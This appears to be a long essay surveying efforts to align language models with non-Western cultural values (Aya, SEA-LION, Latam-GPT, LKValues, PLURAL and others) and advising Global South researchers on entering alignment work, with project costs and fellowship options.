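Aya's second generation, Aya 23, cut the number of languages from 101 to 23 because adding more was hurting performance, according to *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026). The 2026 family, Tiny Aya, has 3.35 billion parameters and expands coverage again, to more than 70 languages. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) uses it to study how models learn to reason in many languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares Tiny Aya with other models of up to 9 billion parameters and finds it strongest in the languages with the most data and behind in those with less, which are the ones Aya set out to serve. Its size probably explains some of this gap, since many of the other models are two or three times as large.

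### Three regional models

AI Singapore, a national research programme, released its first SEA-LION models in 2023. It trained the earliest ones from scratch and built later ones by further training open models from Meta, Google or Alibaba on text in Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. AI Singapore also publishes a test suite, SEA-HELM, with sections on culture and safety. The culture section includes Kalahi, a set of everyday situations and suitable responses written by Filipinos. The safety section tests whether models can recognize toxic text, which is little evidence of whether they would produce it. Neither section compares a model's opinions with those of a population.

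Latam-GPT is a joint effort by institutions across Latin America, coordinated by CENIA, Chile's national AI centre. The partners gathered more than eight terabytes of text, mainly in Spanish and Portuguese. CENIA has presented the model chiefly as having better knowledge of the region's history and culture than foreign models. Such knowledge is useful, but a model can be taught a great deal about Chilean history without changing its advice about ageing parents.

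In Africa, the volunteer network Masakhane took a similar approach several years before Aya, building translation data for some 30 languages. In 2024 the South African company Lelapa AI released InkubaLM, a small model trained from scratch on 2.4 billion tokens (word fragments), most of them in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, isiZulu and isiXhosa. The accompanying paper reports tests of tasks such as translation and recognizing sentiment, but not of values or safety. Because it was trained from scratch, InkubaLM has no preference training from a foreign company, which a model built on an existing chatbot may retain. But with 0.4 billion parameters, it is far too small to advise anyone on a question such as whether to give up a job.

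So none of the three comes with evidence that its values are closer to those of its region, and the Indian models in the previous section show why it isn't safe to assume they are.

### Local tests and value data

Some researchers have directly measured values or harms in a single country. KorNAT, from South Korea, has 4,000 questions on social issues, and its answer key comes from a survey of more than 6,000 Koreans. A model scores well by choosing the answers many Koreans chose, so the test measures agreement with public opinion, which raises difficulties on questions like military rule.

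MiJaBench, from Brazil, avoids that difficulty. It measures how often a model refuses hostile prompts in Portuguese and English aimed at 16 minority groups. The refusal rate varied widely by target group, even within a single model, which an average safety score doesn't show. This variation can be recognized as a fault without a theory of Brazilian values, because no developer intends to protect some minorities and not others.

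In a 2025 project led from India, Banerjee and colleagues built a test and a training set of culturally grounded preferences covering 11 cultures. Small models they fine-tuned on these preferences gave fewer culturally insensitive answers. Like the Aya work on local harms, this shows that preference data can change what a model treats as offensive, but it doesn't show that the model's opinions moved closer to anyone's.

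The most complete national project is *LKValues*, on Sri Lanka (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Tianjin University, two Sri Lankan universities and elsewhere. The team surveyed 205 volunteers online in Sinhala, Tamil and English, and kept the 40 of 51 candidate values that more than half of them endorsed. GPT-5 Mini then labelled Sri Lankan news stories with these values and turned them into about 150,000 training examples, each a situation with a short explanation of the value it supports. For testing, the team wrote 1,000 items that present two statements and ask whether the first, the second, both or neither is justifiable.

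Fine-tuning raised the score of Qwen3.5-4B, a small Chinese model, from 61% to 86%, but part of the gain came from formatting. Before training, 18% of the model's outputs were not valid answers. If it had answered those questions as accurately as the rest, it would have scored about 75% with no change in its judgement. Better Sinhala may explain much of the remaining gain, because the training mix also included 50,000 general Sinhala examples and the comparison is only with the untrained model. An older Aya model's score fell from 73% to 57% after similar training. Muthugala and colleagues suggest that it needed different settings, and that learning to write explanations did not carry over to choosing labels.

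The tested values may also not be distinctively Sri Lankan. They include determination, health and generosity, which few societies would reject, and telling models to judge by Sri Lankan values instead of universal ones made little difference. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 95% without any of this training, while Tiny Aya scored 29%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and often failed to give a valid answer. The benchmark therefore seems to measure competence in Sinhala and in following instructions at least as much as values. It also leaves out Tamil, although the survey included it.

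### PLURAL, from survey answer to trained model

The most direct attempt to change a model's values comes from Cornell University in the US. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with the one behind the Indian study, turns survey answers into preference data. The answers come from the WVS and its European counterpart, which together cover 156,658 respondents in 92 countries.

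Of the survey's 59 groups of questions, they kept the 41 that concern how people ought to live and dropped those about facts or personal habits. They picked 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of sex, age and education. For each person and each group of questions, a language model received the person's answers and background and wrote five triplets, each containing a request for advice, an answer the person would probably prefer and one they would probably reject. A second step expanded both answers to the length of a normal chatbot reply.

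In one example, based on a Brazilian woman in her fifties, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions. The preferred answer advises against striking and recommends official channels, while the rejected one urges solidarity. Agarwal and colleagues report roughly 500,000 triplets, although 2,000 people, 41 groups and five triplets each would make 410,000.

Finally, they trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries (India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe), using DPO. If A is the preferred answer, B the rejected one, p the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and p₀ the original model's probability, DPO minimizes

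loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(A)/p₀(A)) − ln(p(B)/p₀(B))])

The loss falls as A becomes more likely and B less likely than they were at the start. Suppose training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. The bracket is then ln 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the value used here, the loss has only fallen from 0.69 to 0.63, so training keeps raising the probability of A relative to B.

The team tested the results on a different framework, GLOBE, which scores societies on nine dimensions such as assertiveness and respect for hierarchy. Each model answered 900 dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7. The team then measured the average distance between these scores and the country's GLOBE scores. For India, the error fell from 1.30 points to 0.94, or 27.7%, the largest improvement of the five countries. Japan had the smallest, at 15.7%. Telling the original model which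 country the user came from reduced the error by 6% at most.

As a control, the team also generated Indian triplets from invented personas instead of real respondents. With about 5,000 triplets in each case, the survey data cut the error by 18% and the personas cut it by 7%, which shows that the survey answers matter.

However, the five models ended up much more alike than the five countries are. The countries' profiles differ by 0.49 points on average and the models' by only 0.09, which is also small next to India's improvement of 0.36 points. If the Indian model is about as close to the others as the average pair, a model trained on Zimbabwean answers would still cut the Indian error by at least a fifth. Most of the change was probably a shift away from the original Llama that all five models shared, with a small national component. Training on the preferred answers alone, without DPO,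 kept up to 30% of the variation between countries instead of 18%, so DPO is partly responsible for the similarity.

The team also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan, who chose the trained model's answer over the original model's 66% of the time. The figure was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant. The team had picked the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary questions.

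The result may also reflect stereotypes, because raters judged which answer was more typical of values commonly held in their country, not which they agreed with. One Japanese rater described society as valuing harmony but personally put more weight on individual expression. The team also asked about personal agreement but did not report those results because the sample was too small to represent a country.

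All the triplets are synthetic and in English, so the study doesn't show that the trained values would carry over to conversations in Hindi or Portuguese. A hand check of 50 triplets found 98% faithful to the survey answers, but the wider dataset contains implausible details, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. Faithfulness is also a problem when the answers themselves are contentious. When a respondent said that men have more right to jobs than women, the pipeline wrote advice defending that view, and Agarwal and colleagues leave it to others to decide whether a model should learn such advice.

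### Values or only language?

Of this work, PLURAL has the best evidence of changing a model's values in the sense that critics of Western targets mean, but most of the change was probably not specific to a country. Preference training on local harms has changed what models refuse or treat as offensive. This is a narrower achievement but perhaps a more useful one, since fewer people dispute the goal. LKValues raised scores but did not separate changes in values from better Sinhala and tidier answers. Aya's volunteer data and the regional models have expanded language coverage and local knowledge, but there is no good evidence yet that either has moved a model's values towards those of its users.

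The projects that changed models' behavior all specified which answers the model should prefer or refuse to give. Adding more text in a language mostly made the model more fluent in it. Language coverage still matters, because a model must be able to interpret a question in Sinhala before it can answer in a way that fits Sri Lankan culture.

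## Is this a good way into alignment research?

This niche is probably a good way to produce a first paper, but there is little evidence yet that it leads to a job. Researchers who live in a place have an advantage in finding out which AI answers people there would want or object to. However, senior posts are scarce, and AI models can already do part of the work.

### What local researchers can do more easily

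PLURAL shows the advantage. Nobody from Malaysia or Zimbabwe judged the models trained for those countries, because the recruitment website, Prolific, had too few participants there. Agarwal and colleagues had to use another language model's scores instead. A researcher in Harare or Kuala Lumpur could probably find 35 judges through a university or community group within a few weeks.

Even where Prolific had enough people, they were an unrepresentative sample. Of the 68 Indian judges, 53 were men and 52 were under 30. PRISM, an earlier collection of people's conversations with chatbots, covers 75 countries but includes only nine people from India, one from Malaysia and none from Zimbabwe.

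Native speakers can also catch errors that don't show up in translation. In their study of Indian models, Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which models misjudged the sentiment of correctly translated Swahili phrases because they missed the cultural context.

The computing needs are modest. PLURAL trained each national model on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 17,000 to 19,000 examples, adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Researchers can rent such a chip by the hour, and testing a model takes far less computing than training one.

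Living in a country doesn't make someone an authority on it. A software engineer in Lagos may know little about how a farmer in Kano thinks, and a researcher who recruits only fellow students will get a sample as skewed as Prolific's.

### An agenda for students

*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) sets out a research agenda for students and early-career researchers in the Global South. The agenda starts from the problem that models' safeguards weaken in low-resource languages, which have little digital text, and in code-mixed language, which combines two languages in one sentence.

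The agenda has four parts. Local evaluation tests models in the languages and language mixtures that people in a region use. Efficient steering makes a model safer by adjusting a small part of it instead of retraining it all; one of the team's earlier projects adjusted about 3% of the parameters. Participatory alignment replaces generic filters with preference data collected from the communities concerned. Multilingual auditing checks that a fix made in English also works in other languages. When the team corrected models' facts in English, the corrections often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil or Kannada.

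Evaluation and auditing suit beginners best, since this work needs little more than access to a model and someone who reads the language well. Steering requires an open-weight model and some knowledge of how it works internally, and participatory work requires money and trust. The evidence behind the agenda comes almost entirely from four papers that Banerjee and Mukherjee wrote with others in 2025, so an independent audit of newer models would be useful.

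### A first project and its costs

One feasible project is to repeat the Indian opinion test for another country, using models from late 2026, and then ask local people about the models' advice. The original test used 94 questions in up to 24 answer orders, or at most 2,256 queries per model. Assuming 200 tokens per query and $5 per million tokens, that would cost about $2.30 per model. A model that reasons at length before answering could cost many times more and still be affordable.

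Agarwal and colleagues kept only questions with an India–US similarity of 0.6 or less, so a test for Kenya or Peru would need its own selection of questions and might end up with fewer.

A researcher can also control for answer order with fewer queries. *DiSCo* (2026), a study of cultural preferences in language models, rotated four answer options so that each appeared once in every position. Models then chose most letters at rates within five percentage points of the 25% expected by chance. Asking 94 questions in four orders takes 376 queries. To check whether the format creates the result, the researcher could run each query with replies in numbers and in words, and with and without a "no opinion" option. That would take 1,504 queries, still fewer than the original design.

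For closed models that don't output answer probabilities, the researcher can estimate these by asking each question repeatedly and counting the answers. Ten repeats of the 376 queries would cost under $4 at the same assumed price.

A beginner could also copy the noise check that Nguyen and Ahmad used, which has this formula for each question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

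Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of one model's answers across random repeats, σ_prompt is the standard deviation of its answers across rewordings, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the average answers of different models. If they are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, the ratio is 1.125, so the noise is larger than the differences between models and that question shouldn't be used to rank them. Each question takes 30 queries for the wordings and 10 for the repeats, so checking ten questions takes 400 queries per model.

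Hiring human judges costs more than querying models. PLURAL had 31 to 40 judges per country for each comparison, and paid them $8 an hour to compare ten pairs of answers each. If 35 judges take an hour each, the total is $280 before any website fees. Specialist firms charge more. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) reports hourly costs, including recruitment and management, of about $15 in China, $18.50 in South Korea and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore. At those rates, 35 hours would cost about $525 to $1,000.

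A sample of 35 judges can detect only fairly large effects. If each judge makes ten comparisons, the study collects 350 judgements, but they are not independent because the same people and dilemmas recur. In PLURAL, 40 Brazilians favored the trained model 58% of the time, which was not statistically significant but would have been with 400 independent judgements. A preference as strong as India's 72% would probably be detectable. The researcher should also ask judges which answer they personally prefer and publish the result, which PLURAL did not do.

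Both Cornell studies went through ethics review. Someone without a university post may need a partner who can arrange it.

Several workshops suit a project of this size. The Pluralistic Alignment Workshop, scheduled for Seoul in July 2026, accepted work in progress of four to eight pages. It did not treat these papers as formal publications, so authors can usually submit a fuller version elsewhere. AfricaNLP 2026, a workshop in Rabat on African languages, published 30 papers and included 14 more that authors presented without formal publication. The PANDORA Workshop's *Call for Papers* invited work on pluralism for an October meeting in Budapest and online. PlurVA-LLM, a November workshop in Zhuhai, China, planned a shared task on values in China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka.

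The 2026 deadlines for all four have passed. For students, the next opportunity is the research workshop at EACL 2027, a European language technology conference. According to EACL's *Call for Papers*, the workshop offers mentoring and accepts preliminary results, but the first author must be a student.

### Which routes are open in late 2026?

Open research communities are the easiest to join. Aya accepted volunteers without degrees. Masakhane, the African-language network, is still active and sponsored AfricaNLP in 2026. Fellowships pay better but are much harder to get.

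Africa has the widest choice of fellowships, many of them in Cape Town. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from fields such as neuroscience and philosophy into AI safety, scheduled a fellowship there from November 2026 to February 2027. According to Opportunity Desk (2026), it pays $3,000 a month and covers a room, workday meals and a return flight. Applications closed in July.

An earlier Cape Town programme, the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, ended in April 2026. It accepted about one applicant in 100, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The ten fellows came from countries including South Africa, Sudan, India and Brazil, and their mentors included Tan Zhi-Xuan, who gave the 2020 talk on non-Western philosophy. AI Safety South Africa's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* gives the cost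 as $20,500 per fellow and describes Cape Town as an option for researchers who face strict visa rules elsewhere.

The ILINA Program, which supports early-career African researchers, works mostly online. Its 2026 *Junior Research Fellowship* had governance and technical tracks, ran from April to November and paid $5,000. In a separate appeal to donors, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, ILINA sought $12,000 per fellow to match what similar programmes pay.

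Other African programmes focus on policy or a particular group of researchers. Research ICT Africa's *RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows* (2026) describes three-month governance fellowships for four researchers who hold or are studying for a PhD in Southern Africa. *Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) Fellowship* (Ogar, 2025) announces a part-time online programme for Black researchers from April to July 2026. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, at the University of Cape Town, aims to train more than 20 researchers from at least seven countries, according to the UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes*.

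In Asia, the first Singapore AI Safety Fellowship was due to end on 4 December 2026. It offered 5,000 Singapore dollars a month, housing, travel and up to US$30,000 of computing per project, according to SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open*. Its mentors came from institutions including the National University of Singapore and, in China, Tsinghua and Fudan. AI Safety Asia does policy research and trains civil servants, according to Okolo's *A new writing series* (2025).

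Latin America's main centre is the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), founded in 2024. Its scholarship, AISAR, provides six months of mentoring and a stipend. BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI safety community grow* says AISAR took six scholars in late 2025 and would take 15 in its second edition. Two better-known programmes, the Brazilian-founded Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, have closed.

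No Latin American university appears to have a permanent technical alignment laboratory with its own faculty posts and computing. The closest may be FAIR, at the University of Buenos Aires, which BAISH lists as a sister project working on alignment and AI evaluation. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has been the region's main funder of safety training and community-building, with grants totaling very roughly $800,000. If it changed its priorities, many of these efforts could close, as two already have.

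Company and government laboratories are another option. Microsoft Research in Bengaluru, Cohere Labs, AI Singapore and Chile's CENIA already work in this area. India launched an AI Safety Institute in January 2025, but no Latin American government runs one. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from their fellowships. Applicants should check which countries a programme accepts before relying on it.

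### Does the work count as safety?

Some people in the field would class cultural alignment as fairness or language technology, so funders who care mainly about catastrophic risk may not pay for it. BAISH, for example, describes its goal as reducing extinction-level risks.

Whether the objection is fair depends on the project. Weaker safeguards in some languages are a safety problem by any definition, and the harm may reach people who don't speak those languages. A model that gives Nigerian users overly individualist advice about ageing parents has a real fault, but it's hard to see how that would contribute to a catastrophe.

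Others reject the ranking of risks behind the objection. Jonathan Shock, who leads the University of Cape Town's AI initiative, told TechAfrica News (2025) that much safety work has focused on existential risks, with far less attention to election disinformation, surveillance and jobs in Africa. He also argued that tools built for Africa's varied data may be more robust globally, which is plausible but would need testing.

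The two sets of concerns overlap in gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could slowly lose influence over the economy and the state as AI takes over their roles. The Cape Town fellowship included it as a topic, and it has much in common with older Latin American worries about dependence on foreign technology.

A newcomer who wants support from safety funders should probably choose a project on safeguards and name the failure it would help prevent. Those funders will be harder to convince with a project that only measures national opinion.

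### Typecasting, credit and senior posts

Colleagues may come to expect a researcher from Nairobi to work on Kenyan values, although that person could work on any alignment problem. Members of the Buenos Aires hub mostly work on topics other than local values, and have published on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning and on debate between AI systems as a way for humans to supervise them. One Cape Town fellow built a test of whether AI agents know when to share private information, and another studied the conditions under which similar agents cooperate.

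These examples show that the regional programmes don't typecast people. Employers still might, but a researcher can guard against this by choosing a first project that teaches methods useful in almost any model evaluation, such as checking whether a result holds when the wording changes or whether an AI judge agrees with human judges. A second project on another subject would also help.

Credit can also go to Western institutions instead of local ones. All four PLURAL authors were at Cornell, although the project depended on answers from people in 20 countries. Seven of the nine organizers of the Seoul workshop were at US universities and two were at Korean ones. MiJaBench in Brazil shows that local researchers can lead this work, but contributors should agree on authorship and control of the data before collection starts.

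The shortage of senior posts is harder to fix. BAISH runs on 16 volunteers and says its main limits are seniority and time. It appealed for $27,000 to fund one and a half posts for six months, so even its senior jobs would depend on short-term money. For now, people who want to stay in their region may have to combine alignment work with a university or industry job.

### Will AI take over the work?

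Language models wrote all of PLURAL's training examples, and an AI agent could probably run most of the 94-question test with little help. A career built on writing datasets or running standard surveys on models therefore looks risky.

Models have been poorer substitutes for local raters, both in the Aya study of local harms and in tests where they played raters from other cultures. Neither included the flagship models of late 2026, so the gap may already be narrower.

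Even a good prediction of what Zimbabweans would say needs checking against their actual answers. People who can recruit and interview members of a community and earn their trust should therefore stay useful for longer than people who only process the results. It also makes sense to plan for results within months, since a question that looks open at the start of a doctorate may be answered by the end.

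### Where have entrants ended up?

There seem to be no published figures on the later careers of people who started in cultural or multilingual alignment. The closest data are self-reported successes from general safety groups. BAISH says it has helped at least five members into full-time safety roles and 20 into outside fellowships and courses. The five include some of its own directors, and the employers it names are Equistamp, 80,000 Hours and Apart Research, none of which specializes in cultural work. BAISH's group chat has over 250 members and its courses have had more than 80 participants, so only a small share are known to have moved into full-time safety jobs.

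AI Safety South Africa reports that its founder helped at least ten people move into AI safety, including an engineer at a training organization and people who wrote conference papers. It is unclear how many of them would have found similar work anyway. Without better data, it is safer to try one small project before leaving a job or degree for the field.
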